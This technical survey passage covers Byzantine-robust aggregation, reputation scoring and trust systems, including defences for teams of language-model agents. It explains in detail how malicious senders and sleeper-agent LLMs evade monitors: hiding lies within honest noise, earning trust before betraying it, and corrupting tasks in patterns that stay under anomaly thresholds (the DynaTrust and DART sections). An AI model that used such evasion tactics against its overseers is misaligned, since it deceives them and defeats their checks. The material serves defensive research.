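- **Everyone is honest.** Each worker sends *x* 99% of the time and *x* − 10 the other 1%. The average message is *x* − 0.1, so the best value of *x* is 0.1.
- **Thirty-six workers are bad.** Honest workers always send *x*, so the best value is 0. The bad workers send *x* − 10 just often enough to match the first situation, which is about six times per round in total.

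The server receives the same messages in both situations, except for their order. A permutation-invariant method must therefore give the same answer in both, but the best value is 0.1 in one and 0 in the other. In general, the two best values are σ√(δ/6)/μ apart. The loss grows with μ times the square of the distance, which gives an unavoidable error of order δσ²/μ. The lies in this construction are large but rare, and they go unnoticed because honest workers could have sent the same messages.

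Knowing who sent each message would distinguish the two situations. In the first, every worker sends *x* − 10 about once every 100 rounds. In the second, 36 workers send it about once every six rounds and the other 564 never do.

Tracking senders only works if the same workers stay bad. If the adversary could control a different random set of 36 workers in each round, the rare messages would come from all workers equally often, and knowing who sent them would not help. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the bound would then apply to every algorithm, including those that track senders. They suggest registering participants in advance to keep identities fixed. A later section covers senders who replace their identities.

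### The attack on real training runs

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) had already shown the problem in experiments. In its attack, the bad workers estimate the mean and standard deviation of each model parameter from their own honest results, so they don't need to see anyone else's data. They then all report the mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations, choosing a shift small enough that some honest workers will probably be even further from the mean.

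The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A fifth of the workers were bad and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. The attack reduced accuracy, relative to that figure, by 28% when the server took a plain average, 45% with the trimmed mean, 66% with Krum, and 52% with Bulyan, a rule that combines Krum and trimming.

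The robust rules did worse than no defence because they favour messages clustered near the middle, and the bad workers all sent the same message from there. With no defence, all messages are averaged, so the honest majority dilutes the shift the bad workers cause. Baruch and colleagues still don't recommend plain averaging, because extreme messages defeat it.

### Averaging each worker's updates

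Karimireddy and colleagues propose a remedy that uses identity without accusing anyone. Each worker sends a running average of its own gradients, known as momentum:

$$m_{i,t}=(1-\beta)\,g_{i,t}+\beta\,m_{i,t-1}.$$

Here *g* is worker *i*'s gradient in round *t*, and β sets how slowly the average changes. The average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) rounds, which is 10 rounds when β = 0.9 and 100 when β = 0.99.

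If the senders in the running example averaged their errors this way, an honest sender's typical error would fall from 1 to 0.23 with β = 0.9 and to 0.07 with β = 0.99. The biased sender's average would settle around 0.5. With β = 0.99, that is seven standard deviations from the truth, so a rule that looks at only one round can limit it. A bad sender can ignore the formula and send anything, but to pass as honest it has to stay within a much narrower range.

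The server doesn't need a record of who sent what. Identity matters only because each average must combine gradients from a single worker. If the server instead averaged its own combined results over time, the method would still be permutation-invariant and Theorem II would still apply.

To combine the averages, they use centred clipping. The server starts from the previous round's result *v* and moves it towards the new messages, but limits how far each message can pull:

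$$v_{\text{new}}=v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i-v\rVert}\right).$$

Under centred clipping, no message can move the result by more than τ/*n*. With seven senders, τ = 1 and a starting point of 10, a report of 100 moves the result by 1/7, as much as a report of 11 does. Every message still contributes to the result, so the rule keeps rare but honest information that the median discards. In the experiment with unbalanced digits, the imbalance that held the median to 75% did not affect centred clipping.

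With momentum and a suitable robust rule, the bound on the average squared gradient, a measure of how far training still has to go, shrinks in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1n+\delta\right)}.$$

This goes to zero as the number of rounds *T* grows, so the permanent error in Theorem II disappears. The proof for centred clipping covers only up to 10% bad workers. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, momentum generally improved all the robust rules. Centred clipping with momentum performed almost as well as training without an attack, even when more than 10% of the workers were bad.

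The combination can be beaten. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, designed an attack that gets past centred clipping by using the previous round's result as its own reference point. Newer methods such as those in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) and *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) are still based on robustly combining each worker's momentum.

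Memory can also become a weakness if workers change sides, because a worker that has turned honest keeps sending an average that includes its earlier bad updates. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, trained a digit classifier with 17 workers, eight of them bad, and picked a new random set of bad workers at regular intervals. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed when the set changed every 100 rounds, but with β = 0.9 it still worked well when the set changed every 20. In each case the danger begins when the interval between changes is about as long as the memory.

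Their own method keeps almost no memory between rounds. The server occasionally asks workers for many gradients within one round and uses the more precise result to correct its bias. In theory, this matches the convergence rate for fixed identities, up to logarithmic factors, as long as the number of rounds in which identities change grows no faster than √*T*. An attacker who times the changes well can defeat momentum with about √*T* such rounds. Changing identities in every round still defeats any method, as the remark on Theorem II implies.

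### Excluding the suspects

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses workers' identities more directly. In its method, the server adds up each worker's gradients over a window of rounds. It then looks for a worker whose total is close to those of more than half the workers, and excludes any worker whose total is too far from that worker's.

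This works because honest totals drift apart in proportion to √*T* over *T* rounds, while a lie that always points the same way adds up in proportion to *T*. In the running example, an honest sender's errors typically add up to about 6 after 36 rounds, while the biased sender's add up to about 18. A threshold that grows like √*T* will therefore eventually catch any constant lie. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their thresholds never exclude an honest worker, and that bad workers who stay within them do little harm.

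They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them bad. Training on the honest workers alone gave 91.7% accuracy. Their method reached about 92% under the attack of Baruch and colleagues, with a shift of 0.3 standard deviations. Against the same attack, the median, the geometric median, Krum and a fourth defence that keeps no history scored between 21% and 33%.

They also designed an attack against their own method, in which bad workers sent the true gradient multiplied by −0.6. The server caught none of them, but accuracy fell only to 89.3%. On CIFAR-100, a harder task with 100 classes, accuracy was 60% under the same attack, compared with 66% to 69% under the standard attacks. An attacker that stays below the threshold therefore loses much of its influence, but the damage it can still do depends on the task.

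The two approaches rely on different assumptions:

| | Momentum with centred clipping | Excluding suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Random error of honest workers | Limited variance | Limited size, or extreme errors very rare |
| Bad workers covered by the proof | Up to 10% | Under 50% |
| Identities | Fixed throughout | Fixed throughout, or within each window if the server regularly readmits everyone |
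| Where training ends up | A point where the gradient is near zero | Approximately a local minimum |
| Cost of a mistaken judgement | One message has less influence | The server ignores an honest worker until it next readmits everyone, if it ever does |

Karimireddy and colleagues object that a strict limit on the size of honest errors excludes even normally distributed ones. Allen-Zhu and colleagues partly answer this in a footnote that extends their result to errors whose extreme values are sufficiently rare. The result still doesn't cover honest errors with frequent extreme values, which could make an honest worker's total drift far enough that the worker appears to be lying.

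Exclusion can also come too late. The server uses a message before deciding whether to drop its sender, so a worker can behave well for 2,000 rounds and then send one enormous update. When Karimireddy and colleagues tried this attack, training never recovered, while centred clipping withstood it easily. Tracking senders catches persistent lies, but the server also needs to limit the effect of any single message. A separate check on message size would stop this attack, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues mention adding one.

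### When a deceiver leaves no trace

All these defences look for a sender whose messages differ from honest ones over time. In *Deception Under the Veil of Noise*, Noor and Payró (2026) ask when a clever deceiver's messages would differ in this way. They model a game between a predator and its prey, and by "noise" they mean sound, not random error.

In each period the forest makes a sound with a fixed probability θ, independently of the past. If there is a predator, it sees whether the forest is about to make a sound and decides whether to take a step. A step makes a sound too, but a natural sound hides it completely. The prey hears only sound or silence, and doesn't know whether there is a predator. Each step improves the predator's chance of a successful attack, and the predator is infinitely patient. The prey gets a payoff of *k*, between 0 and 1, for staying vigilant. If it relaxes, it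 gets 0 if the predator catches it and 1 otherwise.

The predator should always step when there is a natural sound, because doing so has no downside. If it steps *only* then, a forest with a predator sounds exactly like a safe one, so by Bayes' rule the prey's belief never changes, however long the prey listens. Noor and Payró show that there can be an equilibrium in which the predator imitates a safe forest perfectly and puts off its attack indefinitely, while the prey stays relaxed. This requires the prey's prior belief in danger to be at most 1 − *k*, where *k* is the value of vigilance. If *k* is 0.9, for example, the prior must be 10% or less.

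A more suspicious prey would not relax, so the predator first has to lower the prey's suspicion. It does this by making *more* sound, because a prey that expects a predator to be loud is reassured by silence. Suppose θ = 0.5, *k* = 0.9 and the prey's prior belief that a predator is present is 25%. In the equilibrium that lowers this belief fastest, the predator starts by stepping in two thirds of the natural silences, so the chance of sound when a predator is present is 83%. The first silence lowers the prey's belief to 10%, and the predator can then switch to perfect imitation.

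If there is a sound instead, the prey's belief rises to 36%, and the predator must raise the chance of sound further, to 90%, for the next silence to be reassuring enough. That chance rises to 94% after a second sound and approaches 100% as the streak continues. In a safe forest it would stay at 50%. Deception therefore shows up as streaks of sound that become more likely to continue the longer they last.

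Noor and Payró also study equilibria in which the prey becomes wary after a certain number of sounds. The predator may still leave no trace in the sounds before it attacks, but if it steps during silences, the pattern cannot be independent from period to period. In both kinds of equilibrium, the predator never steps in a constant, positive share of the silences. A relaxed prey would eventually learn to recognise the steady but excessive rate of sounds this would produce.

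The biased sender in the running example makes that mistake, since a constant bias of 0.5 is easy to find with enough rounds. A better liar would keep its errors in the same range as everyone else's, with an average of zero, but make its high errors in rounds where a high estimate benefits it. Neither the 36-round test nor momentum would detect it. To find this liar, the receiver would have to compare each sender's errors with what that sender stood to gain in each round.

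## Scoring each sender and updating slowly

In the running example, the receiver needs about 36 rounds of named errors before it can be confident that one sender always adds 0.5. A reputation system keeps the same kind of record but uses it in every round, long before the receiver is confident about anyone. It works as a loop:

1. The receiver gets a message from a named sender and acts on it.
2. Later evidence, either the truth or the sender's conduct, shows whether the message was good.
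3. The receiver raises or lowers that sender's reputation score.
4. The new score sets the weight of the sender's next message.

The designer has to decide what counts as a bad message and how far one new observation should move a sender's score (the update rate).

### Counting good and bad reports

A standard choice is the beta reputation score, which Jøsang and Ismail introduced in 2002. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives its basic form:

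$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{good}+1}{\text{good}+\text{bad}+2}.$$

A sender with no record scores 0.5, and one good report raises that to 0.67. The formula comes from Bayes' rule. It assumes that the receiver starts out treating every level of reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and that the probability of each report being good equals the sender's reliability. The score is then the receiver's average estimate of that reliability. Estimating reliability is a narrower task than type inference, which tries to identify what kind of agent the sender is.

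The score doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A sender with one good report and a sender with 199 good and 99 bad reports both score 0.67. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a reputation service for AI agents that addresses this by returning a measure of confidence with each score.

The basic formula also gives a report from the distant past as much weight as the latest one. A forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, changes this. As *On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* (2021) sets out, the receiver shrinks the old count before adding the new observation:

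$$\text{good}\leftarrow\lambda\cdot\text{good}+g,\qquad \text{bad}\leftarrow\lambda\cdot\text{bad}+(1-g),$$

where *g* is 1 for a good report and 0 for a bad one. (This is the version with one factor for both counts.) The two counts together can never exceed 1/(1 − λ), so with λ = 0.9 the record holds at most ten reports' worth of evidence.

The service for AI agents instead discounts reports by age, halving each report's weight every three days. An agent with 20 good reports starts at 0.95, and after 12 days without new ones its score falls to 0.69. The agent can't refresh its own score, because only new evidence from others counts.

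How the receiver defines "bad" can matter more than the formula. Suppose the receiver in the running example calls a report bad when it misses the true value by more than 1. Honest senders then send bad reports 32% of the time and the biased sender 38%, and the gap takes about 580 rounds to reach three standard errors. If the receiver instead counts how often each sender is too high, the rates are 50% and 69%, and the gap takes 62 rounds to reach the same threshold, compared with 36 if the receiver averages each sender's errors.

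A receiver that cannot check messages may have to rely on other participants' ratings, but these can be poor evidence. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites an analysis of eBay's feedback forum that found ratings were overwhelmingly positive and largely reciprocal. Some later systems weight each rating by the rater's credibility, so the receiver needs scores for raters as well as senders.

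### How fast the score should move

After 20 good reports, a sender's basic beta score is 21/22, or 0.95. If it then sends only bad reports, its score falls below 0.5 after the 21st. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the 20 good reports count as only 8.8. Six bad reports shrink the good count to 4.67 and bring the bad count to 4.69, which puts the score just under 0.5.

The table extends the comparison to a sender with a longer record. Its last column shows how much the score typically fluctuates for an honest sender that is randomly wrong 10% of the time.

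| Forgetting factor | Bad reports to fall below 0.5, after 20 good | Same, after 1,000 good | Fluctuation of an honest sender's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 1,001 | 0.01 (after 1,000 reports) |
| 0.99 | 17 | 69 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 7 | 0.06 |

If old reports keep their full weight, a sender can send as many bad reports as it has sent good ones before its score drops below 0.5. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, seven bad reports in a row always bring the score below 0.5, however long the sender's record.

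This speed also makes the receiver more likely to ignore an honest sender by mistake. With a factor of 0.9, the honest sender's score averages 0.83, and a single error lowers it by about 0.075. If the receiver ignores anyone who scores below 0.7, two errors in a row are enough to exclude the honest sender, because they lower its score from the average to 0.69. This happens roughly once every hundred reports, so with six such senders, the receiver wrongly ignores one of them about every 17 rounds. The next good report usually restores the sender, so the loss is small unless exclusion is permanent. Without forgetting, an honest sender with 90 good reports and 10 bad ones would need 29 more bad ones in a row to fall below 0.7.

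These figures assume that honest errors are independent, but in practice they often cluster. If fog blocks a robot's camera for six rounds, the robot's score under the faster rule can drop from its average to below 0.5, as a liar's would.

Designers choose slow updating partly to avoid false exclusion and partly because small, persistent lies only show up in a long record. In the running example, when the score counts how often a sender is too high, the biased sender's average score is more than five standard deviations from an honest sender's with a factor of 0.99, but less than two with 0.9. Some systems update even more slowly for senders with good records. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* describes Sporas, where a new rating changes a highly reputed user's score less than it changes other users' scores.

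Slow updating is a poor choice when each bad message does a lot of harm. Suppose all seven senders in the running example have 20 good reports, every honest report counts as good, and one sender then starts reporting 100 every time. The receiver averages the reports, weighted by beta score. The first false report moves the estimate by about 13. Without forgetting, the 21st still moves it by about 7, because the sender's weight has only halved. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the 21st moves it by about 3. No update rate reduces the effect of the first false report, and if the receiver learns the truth ten rounds late, the sender keeps its old weight for ten more rounds. A sender can also build up a good score to exploit it later, which the next section covers.

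### Checking reports against actions

Piazza and Behzadan ran an early test of sender scores in teams that learn to communicate. Their receivers check whether a sender's next action fits the observation it reported. Agents normally send only encoded messages, so the method also requires them to send the observation behind each one. An action counts as consistent if, by the receiver's own value estimates, it is nearly as good as the best one available.

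Trust in every agent starts at 1. If a sender's latest action is consistent, meaning the receiver would have chosen it too, trust rises in proportion to the share of the sender's actions so far that were consistent. Otherwise it falls in proportion to the share that were inconsistent. Piazza and Behzadan multiplied these changes by 3.7, so trust can change quickly. A sender whose first inconsistent action comes at step 20 loses only 0.185. But once 30% of a sender's actions have been inconsistent, another inconsistent action lowers trust by about 1.1, and the next consistent one raises it by 2.6. If trust stays between 0 and 1, as a probability must, either change is larger than the whole range, so trust in that sender depends almost entirely on its latest action.

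The test used Blumenkamp and Prorok's grid-coverage task. Piazza and Behzadan trained a cooperative team of five for 6 million time steps, then trained a self-interested agent for another 6 million while the team's behaviour stayed fixed. In the evaluation, one self-interested agent joined three cooperative ones. When Piazza and Behzadan made the self-interested agent send correct messages, the team did about as well as when that agent sent none, so most of the harm came from its false messages rather than its presence.

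Piazza and Behzadan compared the trust score with a message filter, a neural network trained on the agents' encoded messages that rejects messages unlike those it has learned. At first the two defences led to similar coverage. The cooperative agents then trained for another 6 million steps alongside the self-interested agent, and this changed how the cooperative agents encoded their messages. The filter became ineffective and rejected more honest messages, while the trust score worked as well as before.

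The comparison mainly shows that the filter was out of date. Retraining it on the new messages might have restored its performance, but the designer would have to do so again whenever the agents' encoding changed. The trust score avoids this problem because actions in the grid keep the same meaning.

The score led receivers to wrongly distrust cooperative agents more often than to wrongly trust the self-interested one. One likely cause is that an honest agent also acts on messages from other teammates, so its move may look wrong to a receiver that considers only the observation that agent reported. The multiplier probably makes this worse, since one odd move can wipe out a receiver's trust in an agent with an uneven record. The score did become more accurate as an episode went on.

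### Consensus with evidence from outside the messages

Robots that communicate by radio can also use the signal itself as evidence about the sender. *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2021) applies this evidence to the consensus problem. Each agent starts with a number and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' numbers, until all agents agree. A malicious agent can ignore this rule and keep sending any value, which pulls the other agents towards that value.

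Defences that use only the numbers agents exchange have a classical limit. Honest agents are guaranteed to agree only if there are fewer malicious agents than half the network's connectivity, the number of separate routes between any two agents.

The radio signal provides evidence that does not depend on the numbers. An attacker may invent several false identities to gain influence, but messages from one transmitter arrive with nearly the same pattern of strength across directions. From this pattern, a receiver can calculate a trust observation α between 0 and 1 for each message. A value above 0.5 suggests an honest sender and a value below 0.5 a malicious one, though any single observation may be wrong. Agent *i* therefore adds up its observations of neighbour *j*:

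$$B_{ij}(t)=\sum_{k=0}^{t}\left(\alpha_{ij}(k)-\tfrac12\right).$$

It trusts the neighbour in any round where this total is zero or more. In the simplest version, it then gives equal weight to itself and every trusted neighbour, and none to the rest.

If the observations of honest senders average 0.5 + *d*, the probability of wrongly distrusting one after *n* observations is at most

$$e^{-2nd^2}.$$

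The same bound applies to trusting a malicious sender whose observations average 0.5 − *d*. The bound falls below 1% after 58 observations when honest senders average 0.7, and after 922 when they average 0.55. Halving the average's distance from 0.5 quadruples the number of observations needed.

Yemini and colleagues prove that every honest agent eventually classifies all its neighbours correctly and keeps doing so. The number of malicious agents has no upper limit, because however many there are, they can't vouch for one another: each agent judges each neighbour by its own observations. The proof has four main conditions:

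- The honest agents form a connected network among themselves.
- Observations fall on the correct side of 0.5 on average.
- They are independent across rounds and pairs of agents.
- Everyone knows a limit on how large a legitimate value can be.

Nedich (2026), in *Resilient Distributed Optimization for Cyberphysical Systems*, presents a simulation with 15 honest and 30 malicious agents. Honest agents that learned whom to trust could reach the value they would have agreed on without the attackers. A standard noise-based method, in which each agent discards its neighbours' most extreme values, never reached it. The comparison is somewhat unequal because the noise-based method had no trust observations to use.

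If an agent trusts a malicious neighbour in the first few rounds, the false value affects the agent's own value, which it then passes to others. Classifying the neighbour correctly later doesn't undo this. The honest agents will still agree on a value, but it may be the wrong one. Yemini and colleagues reduce this error by having agents collect trust observations for some time before they start averaging. Their bound on the error shrinks exponentially with the length of this wait, and Nedich notes that the bound grows in proportion to the number of malicious agents.

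Choosing the waiting period is difficult if nobody knows how long the task will last. Ballotta and Yemini (2024), in *The Role of Confidence for Trust-Based Resilient Consensus*, replace it with a gradual change. Each agent holds on to its starting value with a weight *a*ₜ that declines over time:

$$x_i(t+1)=a_t\,x_i(0)+(1-a_t)\sum_{j}w_{ij}(t)\,x_j(t),\qquad a_t=c\,e^{-\gamma t}.$$

The sum covers the agent itself and its neighbours, and *w* is the weight based on trust. The confidence parameter *a*ₜ is high at first, when classifications are unreliable, so neighbours have little influence. The decay rate γ sets how quickly the agent starts to rely on its neighbours.

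In simulations with 50 honest and 10 malicious agents, *c* was 0.9 and the malicious agents sent values around twice the correct answer. When trust observations averaged 0.7 for honest senders and 0.3 for malicious ones, the best decay rate was 0.05, which halves *a*ₜ every 14 rounds. Weaker evidence required slower updating. When the averages were 0.55 and 0.45, the best rate was 0.01, which halves *a*ₜ every 69 rounds. Slower decay always reduced the malicious agents' influence, but if it was too slow, honest agents held on to their starting values for too long and ended up further from the correct average.

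An agent may also need to judge others that it cannot observe, for example when it can send to them but not receive from them. In *Learning Trust Over Directed Graphs in Multiagent Systems* (Akgün, Dayı and colleagues, 2022), an agent judges them by averaging the opinions of neighbours it already trusts. Every agent starts by trusting everyone, but this does not affect the final result. All honest agents eventually classify everyone correctly if information can travel between any two of them through honest agents and at least one honest agent observes each malicious one.

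All these methods assume that honest agents stay honest. The total *B* has no forgetting factor, so it is as slow to change as the basic beta score. If a sender's observations average 0.7 for 500 rounds and then drop to an average of 0.3, its total takes about another 500 rounds to return to zero. Nedich lists changing sets of malicious agents as an open problem, along with observations that depend on earlier ones. Such dependence could matter in practice, because an obstacle that distorts one signal may distort the next hundred in the same way.

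### Scores in language-model teams

In teams of language-model agents, the agent that receives an answer often won't learn the correct one soon, if ever. Defences for these teams therefore tend to use another model as a judge.

In *SentinelNet*, every protected agent runs a small model that scores the messages in a debate. The researchers trained this model on more than 100,000 pairs of examples from simulated attacks to score accurate, constructive responses above misleading ones. After each round, a protected agent ranks the others by their latest message, blacklists the *k* lowest, and ignores their messages for the rest of the debate.

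This is nearly the opposite of slow updating, because a single low ranking permanently excludes the sender. The quota also applies in an entirely honest team, so a protected agent there still excludes at least *k* of its teammates.

The tests used teams of eight agents, three of them adversaries running on a larger model than the honest agents. Across six sets of questions, *SentinelNet* classified 85.9% to 92.1% of agents correctly, well below the "close to 100%" in its abstract. It wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of honest agents, or about one in every two debates. The better of two rival defences classified 74% to 79% of agents correctly.

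Without an attack, the team's accuracy was 97% to 98%. Under attack, its accuracy recovered by the third round of debate to between 90% and 94% for three of the attacks and between 83% and 88% for the other three. The researchers call the second group stronger, but they also left those three attacks out of the scorer's training data. The weaker recovery may therefore partly reflect the scorer's unfamiliarity with them, and a deployed system would face unfamiliar attacks too. The researchers did not test a team with an adversarial majority.

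Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, did. Their scores carry over from one question to the next and start at a default such as 0.5. After each question, a judge gives the team's answer a reward between −1 and 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The update is

$$\text{score}_{\text{new}}=\text{score}_{\text{old}}\,(1+\eta\times\text{contribution}\times\text{reward}),$$

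where η sets the update rate. An agent that contributes heavily to a bad answer loses credibility, and one that contributes heavily to a good answer gains it. When agents answer independently, the system can calculate contributions from Shapley values, which measure how much the reward changes when an agent joins each possible subset of the team. When they talk to each other, a language model reads the conversation and estimates the contributions. A coordinator model then takes the scores into account when it combines the agents' answers.

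The scores move slowly. In one example, the judge assigned an agent 40% of the responsibility for a wrong answer, and the agent's score fell from 0.403 to 0.395, or about 2%. At that rate, it would take about 34 wrong answers to halve the score. In the printed examples, agents with no responsibility for the wrong answer gained credibility, which does not quite match the formula. The scores seem to depend on whether an agent's contribution is above or below an equal share.

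In the main experiments, three of the five agents had instructions to introduce subtle errors. The agents all ran on small models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. Adding credibility scores to the coordinator raised accuracy on school mathematics from 23% to 43% in one arrangement of Llama agents and from 65% to 75.5% in one arrangement of Qwen agents. The scores lowered accuracy by seven points in one case, with Mistral agents answering open-ended research questions.

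These results are weaker evidence of resistance to an adversarial majority than they seem. On the same school mathematics questions, a simple majority vote did better than credibility scores, even though most of the voters were adversaries. That is possible only if some adversaries voted for the right answer, and Ebrahimi and colleagues found that they sometimes did, perhaps because honest agents had persuaded them. On multiple-choice mathematics and statistics questions, accuracy with credibility scores stayed near 31% whether there were one or four adversaries, about six points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The methods without scores never exceeded 24%.

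The scores are also only as reliable as the judge. When a small Llama model replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, the Qwen agents' accuracy on school mathematics fell by 54%. Even GPT-4o mini often rewarded faulty code in a programming test, which corrupted the agents' scores. A stronger judge would help, but Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that it might then be simpler to have the judge answer the questions.

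*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores in teams of ten with three malicious agents. It used a fixed set of answers with no discussion between agents, so the results reflect only how each method combines them. On competition mathematics with no attack, an equal-weight majority vote reached 59.25%, at least as high as beta reputation and every other established score in the test. Averaged over seven kinds of attack, beta reputation did best among these methods, with 54.37%.

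The paper's own system, MiniRep, combines each agent's record with a check of its current answer. It also limits the total weight of agents that run on the same underlying model, since they are likely to make the same mistakes. MiniRep scored 66.75% without an attack and 61.95% under attack. It led the best alternative by about 7.5 points in both conditions, so most of the gain probably comes from choosing better answers in general. Its results on the other tasks were mixed. On a programming test, it scored 1.75 points below majority voting without an attack, and under attack it beat the best established score by only 0.23 points.

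## How senders exploit reputations and new identities

A sender that understands how its reputation score works can behave well until it would gain more from a lie than it would lose from a damaged reputation. It can also abandon an identity with a bad reputation and start again under a new one, send messages under many identities at once, or give false evidence about other senders.

### Earning trust and then betraying it

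Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a receiver that must decide whether to trust a sender without knowing whether it is a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy. The receiver can judge this only by the sender's actions, so a sender becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. An enemy can also build a reputation this way, and at some point it benefits from using that reputation to deceive the receiver.

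A two-round example, with numbers that are not Sobel's, shows when an enemy does better by waiting to lie. In each round, the sender sees whether a hidden state is 0 or 1, with equal chances, and reports one of the two values. The receiver then estimates the state as a number between 0 and 1, and loses the squared error times the round's stakes. An enemy gains whatever the receiver loses. The receiver learns the true state after each round. Let *p* be the probability the receiver assigns to the sender being a friend, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ the stakes in the two rounds.

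Suppose the receiver expects even an enemy to tell the truth in round 1. An enemy that lies then gains *s*₁, but it exposes itself. In round 2 the receiver ignores it and guesses 0.5, which gives the enemy *s*₂/4. An enemy that tells the truth first gains nothing in round 1. When it lies in round 2, the receiver's estimate is off by *p*, so the enemy gains *p*²*s*₂. Telling the truth first is worthwhile if

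$$p^2s_2\ \ge\ s_1+\frac{s_2}{4},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{s_2}{s_1}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p^2-\tfrac14}.$$

If the receiver is 90% sure that the sender is a friend, an enemy will wait to lie only if the second round matters at least 1.8 times as much as the first. If the two rounds matter equally, it lies immediately. If the receiver is only 60% sure, the second round must matter at least 9.1 times as much, because the enemy gains less by lying to a receiver who doubts it.

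When the condition holds, friends and enemies both tell the truth in round 1. A receiver that understands the game therefore learns nothing about the sender from a true report, and *p* doesn't change. A beta score would still rise, because it assumes a sender is equally reliable whatever the stakes.

One defense is to raise the stakes slowly. An enemy then gains less by waiting and is more likely to lie early, when the lie does little harm. This doesn't help against a sender that cares about only one late decision. Another defense is to weight each observation by its stakes. A sender that gives 20 accurate reports with stakes of 1, then lies when the stakes are 100, has an ordinary beta score of 21/23, or 0.91. Weighting by stakes lowers it to 21/122, or 0.17. But the score falls only after the lie has caused harm, so the threat of a low score deters only senders that want to keep using their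 name.

In this example a single false report proves that the sender is an enemy. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to senders with imperfect information, such as company insiders and market gurus. Because honest advisers can also be wrong, and the public cannot easily tell a mistake from a lie, an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

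Suppose honest advisers are right 80% of the time and opportunists are right 60% of the time, and a receiver thinks an adviser has a 10% chance of being an opportunist. One wrong forecast raises that probability to 18%, and three correct forecasts then bring it back below 10%. The receiver would eventually detect an opportunist that kept making errors 40% of the time, but the opportunist can lie less often whenever suspicion is high.

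An adviser can lie even more often if it has better information than receivers realise. If it could be right 90% of the time and receivers expect 80%, it can lie in one message out of eight and still be right 80% of the time. Counting right and wrong forecasts won't expose the lies, however fast or slowly the score changes. The receiver would again have to compare the errors with what the adviser stood to gain.

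### Tests with agents that turn malicious

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, defend teams of language-model agents against sleeper agents, which behave normally until a trigger sets them off. A small model screens every instruction that one agent sends another. It passes doubtful ones to a jury of other agents, which the system picks for their expertise and high trust. The verdict decides whether the instruction goes through, and it also updates the sender's trust, which is a beta score with a heavier penalty for bad behaviour:

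$$\alpha\leftarrow\alpha+\omega r,\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta+\omega\Psi(1-r),\qquad \text{trust}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

Here *r* is 1 for a safe instruction and 0 for an unsafe one, ω is larger for critical tasks, and Ψ is a penalty factor well above 1. When an agent's trust falls below 0.3, the system cuts the agent off and starts a replacement with the same role but none of its memory.

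The tests mixed ordinary programming problems with harmful requests at a ratio of five to one, in four team frameworks running on five models. DynaTrust blocked 92.4% of attacks on average, compared with 48.7% for an earlier defence called AgentShield. DynaTrust also wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks, but this figure doesn't count honest agents removed from their teams. A stricter rule, which isolated an agent after one failed check, blocked 94.8% of attacks but flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks. Teams completed 66.5% of their ordinary work under that rule, compared with 84.9% under DynaTrust and 85.4% with no defence.

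Most of the protection came from checking individual instructions. When Li and colleagues removed the evolving trust scores and kept the rest of the system, it still blocked about 80% of attacks, although it flagged 6.6% of harmless tasks.

The attackers also didn't have to earn trust, because every agent starts with a score of 1. In a 100-turn example, the attacker mixed 20 attacks into its normal work. Its score had dropped sharply by turn 7, but the system didn't cut it off until turn 69. An attacker that knew the rule could last longer. Li and colleagues do not give the value of Ψ, but if it were 10 and all tasks counted equally, an agent could fail almost one check in five indefinitely and keep its score above 0.3.

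*DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) simulates 19 honest agents and three malicious ones that begin to corrupt their work in round 30. After each task, the system computes an anomaly score between 0 and 1. Failure counts for 0.30 of the score, poor quality and a failed independent check for 0.25 each, and lateness and a poor match with the agent's skills for 0.10 each. The system permanently excludes any agent whose average score over its last five tasks reaches 0.65.

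The defense took two rounds to exclude the agent that corrupted all of its work, 11 rounds to exclude the one that corrupted 70%, and 20 rounds to exclude the one that corrupted 60%. It excluded no honest agents. The team's success rate fell from 100% to 87.6% during the attack and then recovered to 99.8%.

Further simulations show the trade-off between speed and false exclusion. When Kumal and colleagues lengthened the window from three tasks to 20, the average delay rose from 6 rounds to 48. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 cut the delay to about 7 rounds but produced a false exclusion rate of 13.2%. Thresholds of 0.55 and above produced no false exclusions, but delays reached 16 rounds.

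The late start was meant to let the attackers build up trust, but the fully malicious agent's reputation in round 30 was still 0.50, its starting value. Kumal and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test an attacker that knows the threshold. Under their weights, a corrupted task scores only about 0.8 if the agent is punctual and well suited to it. An agent that repeatedly corrupted three tasks and then did two honestly would average about 0.5 and never reach the 0.65 threshold. The agent that corrupted 60% of its work presumably did so at random, and so eventually had a stretch with a higher share of corrupted tasks.

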